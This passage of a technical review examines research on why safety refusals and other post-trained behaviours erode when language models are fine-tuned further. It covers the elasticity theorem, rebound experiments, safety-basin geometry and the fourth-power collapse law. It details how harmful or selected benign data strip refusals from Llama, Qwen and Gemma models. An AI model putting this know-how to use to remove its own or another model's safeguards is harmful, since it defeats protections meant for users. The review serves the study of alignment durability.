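which is smallest when q equals p. The excess over that minimum is the KL divergence between the two. A longer code for the post-training data therefore means that the model's predictions have moved away from those data.

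### Three datasets in one tree

Ji and colleagues simplify tokens to zeros and ones and arrange a dataset as a tree. From each node, one branch leads to a 0, another leads to a 1, and a third ends the response. Every possible response is a path from the root to an endpoint, which is labeled with that response's probability.

A model with finitely many parameters can't represent an infinite tree. The paper assumes that a model captures the tree perfectly down to some depth and nothing below it, and that this depth is greater for larger models. The compression procedure cuts the tree at that depth, then applies Huffman coding, which assigns the shortest codes to the most frequent items. It handles longer responses in pieces.

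Three datasets now share one tree. D₁ is large and stands for pretraining, D₂ is small and stands for post-training, and D₃ is smaller still and stands for later fine-tuning. A model trained on all of them learns their average, in proportion to their sizes:

q = ( |D₁| p₁ + |D₂| p₂ + |D₃| p₃ ) / ( |D₁| + |D₂| + |D₃| )

Here |D| is the size of a dataset, and p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities of texts within each dataset. No other distribution compresses the three datasets together into fewer bits. The ratio k = |D₁|/|D₂| is far above 1, and the ratio l = |D₃|/|D₂| is far below 1. The theorem describes how the compression of D₁ and of D₂ changes as l grows.

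### The theorem and the springs

To get an answer, the paper needs to know how each dataset spreads its probability over the tree. It assumes a Pareto distribution, a pattern in which a few responses take a large share and very many take a little, with the same parameters for all three datasets and no dependence between them. The result is

dγ₂/dl = Θ( k · dγ₁/dl ), with both derivatives positive

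where γ₁ and γ₂ are normalized compression rates, adjusted for the number of endpoints in the tree, and Θ means "in proportion to, up to a constant factor". Ji and colleagues read this to mean that later fine-tuning worsens the compression of both datasets, and worsens that of the small one about k times as fast.

The models that Tice and colleagues trained had 550 billion tokens of pretraining and midtraining and about 4 billion of supervised fine-tuning, so k is about 137. Suppose some later data lengthen the code for the pretraining text by a billionth of a bit per token. If the constant factor is exactly 1, the code for the post-training text would lengthen by about 137 billionths of a bit per token. Each code would lengthen by about 550 bits in total, but the loss per token is larger for the post-training text because it has far fewer tokens.

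The constant factor need not be 1, though. In the paper's proof, D₂ worsens k/α² times as fast as D₁, where α is the exponent of the Pareto distribution, and the paper assumes that α is large. If α were 3, the factor of 137 would shrink to about 15. If α were 12, it would fall just below 1 and the asymmetry would disappear. Ji and colleagues say the assumed distribution is their theory's main limitation and call for measurements of the real one. Without those measurements, the theorem can't be used to predict that refusals wear off 137 times as fast as grammar.

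The paper illustrates the result with two springs joined end to end. A pull on the pair puts the same force F on both, and by Hooke's law each stretches in inverse proportion to its stiffness:

F = k₁ Δl₁ = k₂ Δl₂

In the spring analogy, a dataset's size corresponds to stiffness, and the change in KL divergence between the model and that dataset to stretch. Pretraining is the stiffer spring, so it stretches much less than post-training.

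The spring analogy suggests more than the theorem proves. A stretched spring pulls back when released, but a model doesn't change unless it is being trained. And in the paper's interpretation, the model's fit to both the pretraining and post-training data gets worse, though more slowly for the pretraining data. That could explain why post-training erodes first, but not a return to pretrained behavior, which would require the fit to pretraining data to improve.

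### A problem with the sign

The preprint defines the normalized compression rate as log M − γ, where γ is the ordinary rate and M is the number of endpoints in the tree. Since log M is the code length needed when all M endpoints are equally likely, larger values mean better compression, but the paper mistakenly treats smaller values as better. The proof differentiates the quantity as defined, so its two positive derivatives, taken literally, mean that more fine-tuning data improve the compression of both datasets.

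A direct calculation supports neither reading. (It follows from the paper's definitions and does not come from a published critique.) Let C₁ and C₂ be the average code lengths for the two datasets. At the point where the first fine-tuning data arrive,

dCᵢ/dl = ( 1 − Σₓ pᵢ(x) p₃(x) / q(x) ) / (k + 1)

and from this it follows that

k · dC₁/dl + dC₂/dl = 0

Before D₃ arrives, q already minimizes the combined code length of D₁ and D₂, so to first order, any tiny change in q that lengthens the code for one dataset shortens the code for the other by the same amount. This argument requires q to give every text in D₃ nonzero probability, which the Pareto assumption guarantees. The cancellation does not appear in the proof because the simplified expression for D₁ omits a term as large as the answer.

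So the factor k remains, and it is now exact and independent of α. But compression improves for one dataset and worsens for the other, and the content of D₃ determines which one worsens. If the datasets are unrelated, as the paper assumes, compression of D₂ improves slightly, because D₃ adds some probability to texts that D₁ makes rare. If D₃ conflicts with D₂ strongly enough, as harmful answers conflict with refusals, compression of D₂ worsens, compression of D₁ improves, and the model does move closer to its pretraining data.

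This repaired version fits the idea of rebound better than the original, at least for adversarial fine-tuning. It does not explain the effects of benign fine-tuning, because by this calculation unrelated data should slightly strengthen the fit to post-training.

### One optimum is not a training history

A larger difficulty is that the theorem compares the best model for D₁ and D₂ with the best model for all three datasets, as though a developer had retrained from scratch on all the data. Suppose the later fine-tuning uses 40 million tokens, which is large for a custom dataset. Added to 554 billion, that is about 0.007% of the total. The new optimum is then 99.993% the old distribution and 0.007% the new one, so every text keeps at least 99.993% of its former probability. If the old model refused 98% of harmful requests, the new one would refuse at least 97.99%, whatever the added data contained.

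Real models lose their refusals after fine-tuning on far less data than the theorem would require, because fine-tuning trains only on the new data and doesn't weight it by its share of all the training data. The theorem compares the sizes of two changes that are both tiny under its assumptions, so it doesn't explain why one of them is large in real models.

The starting point is also unrealistic. If ordinary text follows a harmful request with a real answer nine times in ten, and post-training data always follow it with a refusal, then mixing the two at 137 to 1 gives a model that refuses about 11% of the time. A chat assistant refuses far more often than that because its post-training came last. The special formatting of chat data, which web text lacks, could explain the difference by giving post-training its own branch of the tree, but then the size of D₁ would have no influence there,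 because D₁ has no text on that branch.

The theory can also be read more loosely, as describing which compromises a network makes when it lacks the capacity to fit all its data well. Fitting the smallest dataset less closely raises the total loss least. This is reasonable when the network trains on everything at once. Later fine-tuning, however, never computes a loss on D₁ or D₂, so it cannot compare the effects of fitting each one less closely. Any remaining influence of the earlier data must come through the weights they produced, for instance because changing those weights in some directions does more harm than in others. Dataset size alone doesn't establish that the loss has this shape.

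Ji and colleagues acknowledge part of this gap. They write that cost kept them from checking elasticity systematically throughout pretraining and alignment, and they leave open how much data the effect requires.

### Is it easier to go back than forward?

The paper's experiments could be right even if the proof of its theorem is wrong. To test resistance, the researchers gave a base model one pass of supervised fine-tuning and saved a copy after each third of the data. Each copy then answered a set of held-out prompts. The researchers trained earlier copies on later copies' answers ("forward" training) and later copies on earlier copies' answers ("backward" training). If pretrained models resist change, backward training should be easier, and the researchers measured ease by the training loss.

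They used three Llama models and three datasets: Alpaca (ordinary instructions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and the safe part of BeaverTails (a collection of safe and unsafe replies). With three pairs of copies in each case, that makes 27 comparisons, and the backward loss was lower in every one. The gaps vary widely:

| Base model | Data | Copies compared | Backward loss | Forward loss |
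|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | Alpaca | second and third | 0.2268 | 0.3229 |
| Llama2-7B | Alpaca | first and second | 0.1589 | 0.2018 |
| Llama2-13B | BeaverTails | second and third | 0.2320 | 0.2327 |
| Llama2-7B | TruthfulQA | second and third | 0.1719 | 0.1721 |

The paper gives no error bars for these losses, and the two smallest gaps could easily be noise. But all 27 comparisons go in the same direction, which is hard to attribute to chance even though they share models and data.

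It may have a duller cause. The two losses in each pair come from different texts. For answers written by a model g, the loss of the model in training splits into two parts,

loss = H(g) + KL(g ‖ model)

where H(g) is the entropy of g's answers, a measure of how varied they are. Only the second part reflects how far the model still has to go. If later copies give more varied answers than earlier ones, forward training will show a higher loss even when both directions are equally easy. Subtracting each writer's loss on its own answers would remove this problem, and the published comparison uses the raw losses.

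The two directions also differ because the second copy was trained from the first. Backward training returns the second copy to a state it has already been in, while forward training takes the first copy to a new one. A model might return easily to any recent state, whether pretraining or something else produced it. None of the 27 comparisons uses the pretrained model itself as the target. To tie the result to pretraining, a test would need to fine-tune a pretrained model into one state and then another, and show that the model returns more easily to the pretrained state than to the first fine-tuned state.

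### Training a model one way and then the other

To test for rebound, Ji and colleagues chose behaviors with a clear opposite. In one task, models continued IMDb film reviews from their first two to eight tokens, and a classifier measured the share of positive continuations. In the other, models answered questions from BeaverTails, and a scoring model rated the safety of the replies. The researchers trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 positive (or safe) examples, then on 100 to 2,000 negative (or unsafe) ones.

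The models with more positive training started higher, fell faster after a small number of negative examples, and finished lower. In every case, the decline then slowed and leveled off. The authors interpret the early drop as rebound, because the model is still far from its pretrained distribution, and the plateau as resistance, because the model is now close to it.

But the second stage trained directly against the first. The one-weight model in the previous section also changes quickly at first and then slowly, with no pull toward pretraining. A curve that flattens could be settling near the pretrained state or near the negative data, and the two can't be told apart by scores for sentiment or safety.

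The crossing of the curves is harder to explain. In the one-weight model, whichever copy starts higher stays higher, so the model can't account for a copy that starts higher and finishes lower. A pull toward pretraining doesn't explain this either, because it would draw all the copies toward the same level without sending the one that began furthest away past the others.

The finding also conflicts with the theorem. More positive examples mean a larger D₂, and so a smaller k and l. In the spring analogy, the soft spring has become stiffer and should stretch less under the same pull. The theorem therefore predicts that a model trained on 10,000 positive examples will hold up better than one trained on 1,000, but the experiment found the reverse. The paper attributes rebound to the distance from the pretrained distribution, which does not appear in the theorem. Elasticity thus contains two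 ideas that conflict here, that post-training becomes more fragile as its share shrinks and that it becomes more fragile as it gets stronger.

In further runs, the pattern also appeared when the researchers used DPO for the reversal, with negative texts as the preferred answers, and when they trained on negative reviews first and positive ones second. The result with the order swapped rules out a peculiarity of positive text as the cause, but it doesn't isolate a pull, since the second stage opposes the first in both orders.

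Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the performance of larger models fell faster at first and more slowly later. The researchers also saw elasticity in a 72-billion-parameter model. They then repeated the test on two sets of copies of TinyLlama, a small open model. One set was saved after 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens of pretraining, and the other after 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 trillion. In each set, the copies with more pretraining had a faster initial fall in performance.

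Both trends have other possible causes. Larger models generally learn more from each example, so they may have picked up the negative data faster. Training the untouched base models on the same negative examples would show how much of the difference this explains. The TinyLlama copies come from different points in one run, so their learning rates also differ. Springer and colleagues found that longer pretraining makes small models more sensitive to disturbance in general. If that applies here, it could speed up the loss of a post-trained behavior even if the models have no tendency to favor the larger dataset.

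### Tests on newer models and harmless data

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, repeated the rebound experiment with three random seeds. They used the Alpaca data to teach the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B to follow instructions, then trained them on safe answers to harmful requests, and then on unsafe ones. Safety fell rapidly back to its starting level, regardless of how long the safety training had lasted. Models trained to misbehave returned to normal just as readily.

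This confirms that the reversal is fast, but it only partly supports the stronger claim. If every copy returns to the same baseline in a similar time, the copies that had moved further do move back at a faster rate. But the striking feature of the original curves was that these copies ended up worse than the rest, and here they don't.

Huang and colleagues also propose a different mechanism. They derive how a small step of supervised fine-tuning changes S, the probability of an aligned answer. In the simplest case they consider, where training on one text has no side effects on others, the change is proportional to

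S(1 − S) × [ (1 − S) N₋ − S N₊ + D ]

D is the push from the new training data. N₊ is the sum of the squared probabilities of the model's aligned answers. It measures how narrow those answers are, and it equals 1 if the model always gives the same answer and approaches 0 if its answers are very varied. N₋ is the same quantity for misaligned answers. The paper calls the two terms containing N the rebound force.

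That force depends on the model's present answers, not on its pretraining, and it vanishes at S = N₋/(N₊ + N₋) whatever the base model's value of S was. If both kinds of answer are equally narrow, it vanishes at S = 1/2. A model whose refusals all sound alike has a high N₊ and is pushed down strongly, even if its pretraining was short. In the full theory, the force is not entirely independent of pretraining, because the side effects of training on one text depend on the whole network, most of which pretraining built. The researchers could not measure the forces in models of this size, so they describe their experiments as consistent with the theory and not as a direct measurement.

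To test whether narrowness mattered, they prepared four sets of safe answers, ranging from a single fixed template to a deliberately varied mixture of styles. Among equally safe models, those trained on narrower answers lost their safety faster. This held whether the second stage of training used unsafe answers or Alpaca, a dataset unrelated to safety. Each comparison used the same base model, so the amount of pretraining cannot explain the difference.

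The Alpaca result doesn't establish that training on harmless data pulls models back toward pretraining, because the models had already trained on Alpaca before their safety training. Further training on it may have returned them to that earlier fine-tuned state instead.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) made a more direct attempt in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. They fine-tuned chat models on Dolly, a set of 15,000 harmless instructions and replies, and measured how much the resulting outputs differed from those of the original base model and those of the chat model. They compared training on the 3,000 examples with the largest gradients, 3,000 with gradients near the median, and 3,000 drawn at random. An example has a large gradient when the model's own answer differs greatly from the answer in the data.

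| Model | Examples | Success rate of harmful requests | Divergence from base model | Divergence from chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | largest gradients | 18.4% | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | random | 12.7% | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | near the median | 5.8% | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | largest gradients | 15.1% | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | random | 9.8% | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | near the median | 4.9% | 0.68 | 0.06 |

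Before fine-tuning, harmful requests succeeded 2.1% of the time with Qwen and 3.2% with Llama. The examples that did the most harm also left the models closest to their base versions, and the order is the same in both families. This is the best available evidence that models drift toward their pretrained state during benign fine-tuning.

The comparison still doesn't show a pull toward the base model, because it omits how far the chat model had diverged from the base model before fine-tuning. It ranks the three selections but doesn't show how far training on any of them moved the chat model back. Bach and colleagues also found that the large-gradient examples mostly differed from the chat model's usual format, such as classification tasks with terse answers where the chat model would have written at length. Base models haven't been trained to write long, polite replies, so teaching a chat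 model to be terse may make it resemble its base model simply because the examples have short answers.

The researchers also looked for the pull in the weights. They compared the gradients with the direction from the chat model's weights back to the base model's, using the 1,000 parameters that alignment had changed most in each part of the network they examined. In Qwen's last layer, gradients from the large-gradient examples matched this direction somewhat better than those from the median examples, with a cosine similarity of 0.119 against 0.104 in one component. In Llama's last layer, the corresponding figures were 0.104 and 0.102. Middle layers showed no difference in either model. Bach and colleagues call this support preliminary and add that their method of choosing data works whether or not the explanation is right.

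Their results are evidence against dataset size as the main variable. All three selections had the same number of examples from the same collection, yet one raised the success rate of harmful requests to Qwen to 18.4% and another raised it only to 5.8%. The theorem's formula takes into account only the amount of later data.

The most direct negative result comes from Tice and colleagues, who gave their post-trained models further harmless training and report no evidence of the predicted elasticity. Misaligned behavior stayed at the same level as at the end of post-training.

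### What relative size would predict

Elasticity differs from other explanations in that durability depends on the ratio of post-training data to pretraining data. Doubling the pretraining data while keeping post-training fixed should make post-trained behavior more fragile. Doubling both should leave its relative fragility unchanged, whereas if durability depended on the absolute amount of post-training, the behavior should become sturdier. These two explanations could be distinguished by training a grid of models with several amounts of pretraining and several amounts of post-training, then giving them all identical later training. Ji and colleagues have results from varying each amount separately. Across the TinyLlama copies, the trend agrees with the theorem, subject to the confounds above. Across different amounts of positive training, the trend is the opposite of what the theorem predicts.

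The ratio also applies within post-training. Safety examples made up an estimated 0.05% of the tokens in the models of Tice and colleagues, so if D₂ means safety data alone, k rises from about 137 to roughly 2,000. Refusals should be about fourteen times as fragile as post-training in general, up to the same unknown constant. Behaviors that fill most of the post-training data, such as answering in chat format, should be less fragile. Researchers could test this without new pretraining by fine-tuning a single post-trained model further and tracking how well many of its post-trained behaviors survive.

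The theorem does not establish that larger models rebound more strongly, because model size determines only the depth at which the tree is cut, and the theorem does not connect that depth to faster rebound. The link with size was observed in the Qwen experiments, and the paper leaves a quantitative account of it to future work. The link with pretraining data does follow from the theorem, through k. A related prediction is that pretrained abilities should themselves become harder to disturb as pretraining grows, but the overtraining experiments of Springer and colleagues contradict this in some models.

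The theory implies that a behavior taught by a given set of examples should be equally fragile whether those examples came first or last, because the union of D₁, D₂ and D₃ is the same in any order. If moving the same examples from post-training into pretraining makes the behavior last longer, relative dataset size cannot be the whole explanation.

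## The shape of the loss landscape

The geometric explanation for the durability gap treats a model as a point in a space with one dimension per parameter. Each point has a height, the loss on some behavior, and the resulting surface is called a loss landscape. On this account, pretrained abilities lie in a wide basin, where the weights can change a lot before those abilities suffer, and post-trained behavior lies in a narrower region inside it. The same fine-tuning run can therefore move a model out of the narrow region while keeping it well within the wide basin.

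### What a step costs

At the minimum of a loss there is no slope, so the cost of a small move depends on how sharply the surface bends. For a displacement d in one direction, the loss rises by about

ΔL ≈ ½ h d²

where h is the curvature in that direction. A shift of 0.1 costs 0.005 where the curvature is 1, and 0.5 where it is 100. Turned around, a hundredfold higher curvature makes the region of tolerable loss ten times narrower.

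With many parameters, the displacement becomes a vector Δ and the curvature a matrix H, the Hessian, which holds the second derivatives of the loss:

ΔL ≈ ½ Δᵀ H Δ

The eigenvectors of H are directions in parameter space, and each eigenvalue is the curvature in its direction.

Work on language models often uses the Fisher information matrix instead,

F = E[ s sᵀ ], with s = ∇ log p(y|x; θ)

averaged over prompts x that test the behavior and answers y drawn from the model. The vector s records how strongly each parameter affects the probability of the answer. After a small change Δ, the KL divergence between the old model and the new one is about ½ ΔᵀFΔ. A model's divergence from itself is zero, so every model sits at the minimum of this particular loss. F can therefore describe how easily a behavior changes even if training never perfected it.

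### Random directions

Peng and colleagues introduced the term "safety basin" in 2024. According to *AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), it is a region around an aligned model's weights where random changes leave the model's safety intact. Outside the region, safety declines sharply.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, extended the idea to other abilities. They added increasing amounts of random noise to the weights of Llama, Qwen and Mistral chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They tested general knowledge (MMLU), mathematics (GSM8K), programming (HumanEval) and refusal of harmful requests (AdvBench). The scores stayed level up to some amount of noise and then collapsed. For refusals in Qwen2.5-7B, a statistical test gave 99% confidence that over 90% of random directions leave the score unchanged at a noise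 level of 0.01 per weight.

The flat floor partly comes from the scoring, which counts each answer as a success or a failure. A model that always chooses the likeliest token will refuse whether it favors refusal by a wide margin or a narrow one. When the researchers scored likelihoods instead, the surface sloped smoothly and the basin disappeared. They argue that the scoring doesn't fully explain the flat floor, because noisy models often reworded their solutions and still reached the right answer. The basins appeared only in larger models. Qwen's half-billion-parameter version had a smooth landscape even with success-or-failure scoring.

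Chen and colleagues describe pretraining as forming a broad basin of basic abilities and alignment as forming narrower basins near it. Their measurements only partly fit this description. In Mistral, the safety basin was much narrower than the general-knowledge basin, but in Llama and Qwen the two were equally wide, and programming had the narrow basin. The researchers tested only finished chat models, since base models can't hold the conversations their tests require. They used the kind of ability to infer which stage produced each basin, and did not measure a basin before and after post-training.

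### Directions that do damage

Chen and colleagues also searched for the worst direction, which does more damage than a random one. They adjusted a displacement of fixed length until it raised the loss as much as possible. Along that direction, every ability, including general knowledge, collapsed at the smallest step they measured. Pretrained abilities are therefore not robust in every direction, and the width of the basin depends on the direction in which it is measured.

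Fine-tuning falls between these extremes. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B in several ways and then moved the model along the resulting directions, scaled to a common length:

- Along the direction to the developer's own further-trained version, safety held up about as well as it did under random noise.
- Along the direction from one pass over the harmless Alpaca data, the basin was narrower and sharper.
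- Along the direction from ten steps on harmful data, safety collapsed quickly, while general knowledge, mathematics and programming stayed intact.

In the last result, the durability gap appears along a single line through parameter space. But the gap depends on the direction chosen, because the same model's safety and general-knowledge basins had been equally wide when measured with random noise.

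The paper also proves a lower bound on the score after any fine-tuning. Let S(θ) be a score between 0 and 1, and let S̄(θ) be its average after adding random noise with standard deviation σ to each weight. If fine-tuning moves the weights a total distance D, then

S̄(after) ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(S̄(before)) − D/σ )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. The averaging makes the bound possible, since the averaged score can't change abruptly even if the original score does. A wider basin permits a larger σ and so guarantees more.

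The guarantee is very weak because it covers every direction, including the worst. For Qwen's refusals, Chen and colleagues use σ = 0.003 and an average score of 0.9, so the guaranteed score falls to 0.5 at a distance of about 0.004. Random noise with this σ, spread over 7 billion weights, has a length of about 250. A single Adam step that moves every weight by 0.00002, the learning rate recommended for Llama-2, has a length of about 1.7, so the guarantee is effectively zero after one such step. Chen and colleagues call the bound loose, and it can't explain why one behavior lasts for thousands of steps and another fails within a hundred.

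They also suggest a rule of thumb that random noise should do more damage than benign fine-tuning, which is meant to improve the model. That agrees with the earlier experiment on Qwen3-0.6B, in which random noise ruined arithmetic but a real post-training update of the same length did not. But fine-tuning on Alpaca damaged refusals more than noise did.

*AsFT* measures how far a chat model's weights can move in different directions before its safety fails. Yang and colleagues define the alignment direction as the difference between the chat model's weights and its base model's, and they obtain a harmful direction by fine-tuning on harmful data. Llama-2 stayed safe up to a relative displacement of 0.1287 along the alignment direction but only 0.0099 along the harmful one, a ratio of 13. The ratio was 44 for Qwen-2 and 67 for Gemma-2. They call the region in which a model stays safe a narrow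 safety basin.

Their defense adds a penalty on movement away from the alignment direction. With 1,000 training examples, a tenth of them harmful, it cut the share of unsafe answers from 17.6% to 4.0% in Llama-2 with no loss of accuracy on the task. A penalty on movement along the alignment direction did not protect the model in this way.

The paper describes all movement perpendicular to the alignment direction as dangerous, but this claim is broader than its measurements support. Random directions are nearly perpendicular to the alignment direction, and a model can move far along them without losing safety. The safe region is narrow in the direction that harmful training moves the model.

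The angle between the alignment and harmful fine-tuning directions is also relevant to elasticity. If harmful fine-tuning simply undid alignment, the two directions would be nearly opposite, with a cosine similarity near −1. The measured similarity averaged 0.0006, so they were almost perpendicular. That can easily happen in such a high-dimensional space, so it doesn't rule out a small component that reverses alignment, but Llama-2 lost its refusals mostly by moving in a new direction.

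### The fourth-power law

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that an update can start out perpendicular to the sensitive directions and then bend into them, because the fine-tuning loss is curved. (Max Springer, the first author, is not the Springer of the overtraining study.) This could explain how training on a benign dataset moves a model in a harmful direction, even though nothing obvious in the data pushes it that way and random drift hardly moves it along any small set of sensitive directions.

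The two-parameter loss x + cxy shows how the training path bends. At x = 0 and y = 0, the loss slopes only in x, so training initially lowers x without changing y. Once x is negative, the term cxy creates a slope in y, so y changes too. After training time t, x is about −t and y is about ½ct². If safety depends on y, a defense that checked only the first step would miss this change.

The general derivation has the same form. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start, H its Hessian, and P the projection onto the safety-sensitive directions, with safety curvature at least λ in each. In plain gradient descent, t is the learning rate times the number of steps. Then

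θ(t) − θ(0) ≈ −t g + ½ t² H g

P(θ(t) − θ(0)) ≈ ½ t² P H g, because P g ≈ 0

safety loss ≳ ½ λ ‖½ t² P H g‖² = (λ/8) ‖P H g‖² t⁴

Displacement in the sensitive directions grows with the square of training time, and the loss grows with the square of that displacement. The loss therefore grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the time multiplies the loss by 16. A tenth of the way through training, the loss is only one ten-thousandth of its final value, so safety could seem stable for a while and then appear to fail suddenly.

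The result depends on three conditions, which Springer and colleagues together call the Alignment Instability Condition. Safety must depend on a small set of high-curvature directions (low-rank sensitivity), the initial fine-tuning gradient must be nearly perpendicular to them (initial orthogonality), and the curvature of the fine-tuning loss must push the path into them (curvature coupling). If the initial gradient already points into the sensitive directions, which might happen with harmful data, displacement grows in proportion to t and the loss in proportion to t².

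The proof has a gap where it combines its two halves. It subtracts an error term of order t³ from a gain of order t⁴. For small t the cubic term is larger, so the stated bound can be negative exactly where the law should apply.

A different argument gives the same exponent without assuming that the path bends, so a measured fourth-power curve would not establish that it had bent. This argument follows from the definitions and does not come from a published critique. KL divergence is never negative. If the initial direction has exactly zero safety curvature, the t² term vanishes, and the t³ term must vanish too, since otherwise the divergence would be negative for small t of one sign. The loss therefore starts at the fourth power or higher, even on a straight path. If orthogonality is only approximate, a small t² term remains and dominates at first, so the law can hold only after that term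 stops dominating and before the approximation fails.

The published experiments don't test for the fourth power. One experiment estimates the Fisher matrix from 100 safe answers to harmful questions, and a few eigenvalues dominate. This supports low-rank sensitivity, although a matrix built from 100 gradients can't have a rank above 100.

Another experiment fine-tunes Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B on seven datasets and computes an overlap score, essentially ΔᵀFΔ for the finished weight change. A judge model rated the answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. The table gives ratings for Llama, which scored 1.11 before fine-tuning:

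| Fine-tuning data | All weights trained | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| 100 grade-school mathematics problems | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 Alpaca examples chosen to weaken safety | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful examples | 4.51 | 4.89 |

When the researchers trained all the weights, the overlap score was clearly higher for the harmful examples and the two kinds of bad advice than for ordinary data. The score did not identify the specially chosen Alpaca examples, and under LoRA it no longer tracked harmfulness clearly.

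This is evidence for the quadratic formula, since movement in high-curvature directions was associated with lost safety. It does not test whether the path bends into those directions, because the score uses the total displacement, which would be the same whether the path began in them or curved into them later. Springer and colleagues report that the coupling term took too much computation to calculate. Two of the LoRA results are also hard to reconcile with the paper's description of degradation as unavoidable, because Llama was no more harmful after training on summaries or mathematics than before.

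A direct test would measure refusal probabilities after each of the first few dozen steps and fit the exponent. It would also need to compute how much the path bends, since the exponent alone can't distinguish between the explanations.

### Damage in the last layers

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, used the same kind of geometry but reached a different conclusion about how alignment affects it. They started with the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B and gave some copies extra safety training, on either 256 examples or on the order of 10,000. Then they fine-tuned each copy on 100 random Alpaca examples for five passes in batches of 20, which is only 25 steps.

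| Model | Extra safety training | Unsafe answers before | Unsafe answers after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | 6.2% | 75.4% | 68.6 | 55.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 256 examples | 0% | 85.7% | 66.5 | 52.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 10,000 | 0% | 59.6% | 63.1 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 7.3% | 63.6% | 74.3 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 256 examples | 0% | 72.4% | 74.0 | 70.9 |
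| Qwen2.5-7B | about 10,000 | 0% | 67.5% | 73.7 | 68.7 |

The paper's description of the loss of general ability as mild is accurate for Qwen but not for Llama, which lost 14 to 16 points on MMLU. After 5,000 Alpaca examples, Llama scored between 28 and 31, where random guessing would score 25. The durability gap was large in these runs, but pretrained knowledge also degraded when fine-tuning was aggressive enough.

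To measure curvature, the researchers computed a Fisher matrix for each block of weights and took its largest eigenvalue as the block's sharpness. They used 100 harmful prompts paired with refusals for safety, and 100 questions from SciQ, a science test, for comparison. Before the extra training, the measured curvature was already more concentrated for safety than for science, with the largest eigenvalue in each block accounting for 49% of it for safety and 27% for science.

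Safety training then reduced safety sharpness about 100-fold across most of the network. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples flattened the middle layers further but raised sharpness in the last layers. Sharpness rose 11.2-fold in the final layer's output projection, the matrix that returns the feed-forward block's result to the network's main stream. In the science comparison, it rose only about 1.2-fold.

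Guo and colleagues interpret this as a failure of routing, in which the model still detects that a request is harmful but its last layers no longer turn that into a refusal. In the damaged model, the signal for refusing still grew through the middle and late layers, but the signal for complying grew earlier and ended up stronger. Replacing the damaged model's internal state at the final layer with the safe model's restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing.

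That percentage is less informative than it seems, because copying the state after the final layer is almost the same as copying the answer. Only a normalization and a conversion into token scores remain after that point. The same replacement restored less in earlier layers, which is better evidence because it means the last layers themselves contribute to the failure.

Recovery was also quick. After the 100-example fine-tuning, ten safety examples brought unsafe answers back to 0%. Starting each answer with an apology cut unsafe answers from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama model with 256 safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the model with about 10,000. A fixed phrase can't teach a model which requests are harmful, so the model must have kept much of that knowledge.

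The researchers also tested whether a few unusual examples cause the damage. Using two published methods, they selected the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety. Training on these still produced unsafe answer rates of 52.7% to 70.6%, compared with 63.4% to 83.0% for random examples. The paper describes the damage as comparable, but the low-conflict examples did less harm in five of the six comparisons, by 9 to 29 points. Conflicting gradients make the damage worse, but refusals can collapse even without the examples that conflict most.

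### Is aligned safety sharp or flat?

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* attributes fragile safety to sharp curvature, while *When Safety Routing Breaks* reports that safety training makes the landscape much flatter. These findings are more compatible than they seem because they rest on different comparisons. In their experiments, Springer and colleagues call a few directions "sharp" relative to the rest of the same model, whereas Guo and colleagues compare the largest eigenvalue before and after training. If safety training divided every eigenvalue by 100, the curvature would be a hundred times smaller but just as concentrated.

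Neither experiment measures exactly the Fisher matrix used in the theory, which averages over answers the model itself would give. Both used fixed answers instead. One used safe replies from a public dataset and the other used refusals from the safety-training set, so the measured curvature partly reflects how well the model has learned those answers.

Suppose a refusal depends on a single score z and has probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The slope of log p with respect to z is 1 − p, so the fixed-answer measure is (1 − p)². If training raises p from 0.9 to 0.99, the measure falls 100-fold, from 0.01 to 0.0001. The true Fisher information, p(1 − p), falls only about ninefold, from 0.09 to 0.0099. If fine-tuning then lowers p to 0.967, the fixed-answer measure rises roughly elevenfold.

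The large changes that Guo and colleagues report could therefore come largely from the models first learning the refusals and then partly losing them. In that case, the renewed sharpness would result from the failure rather than cause it. But a change in p alone would scale sharpness equally in all layers, so it doesn't explain why sharpness rose in the last layers and fell in the middle ones. This makes the evidence for where the damage occurred stronger than the evidence for how large it was.

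The evidence still conflicts on what curvature predicts. A hundredfold reduction in curvature should let a model move ten times as far before suffering the same damage under the quadratic formula, and should allow about 3.2 times as much training under the fourth-power law. Extra safety training brought no such gain. Llama with about 10,000 safety examples did somewhat better than the original chat model, but Llama with 256 did worse, and so did both Qwen versions. Either the measured flattening is mostly an artifact or curvature at the starting point predicts durability poorly, perhaps because 25 steps at this learning rate take the model beyond the range where the formula holds.

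### Explanation or restatement

It can be circular to say that refusals are fragile because they lie in a narrow region. If "narrow" only means that fine-tuning soon destroys the behavior, the claim restates the observation. It becomes an explanation if researchers can measure width before fine-tuning and use it to predict durability, and if they have a reason why pretraining should produce the wider basin.

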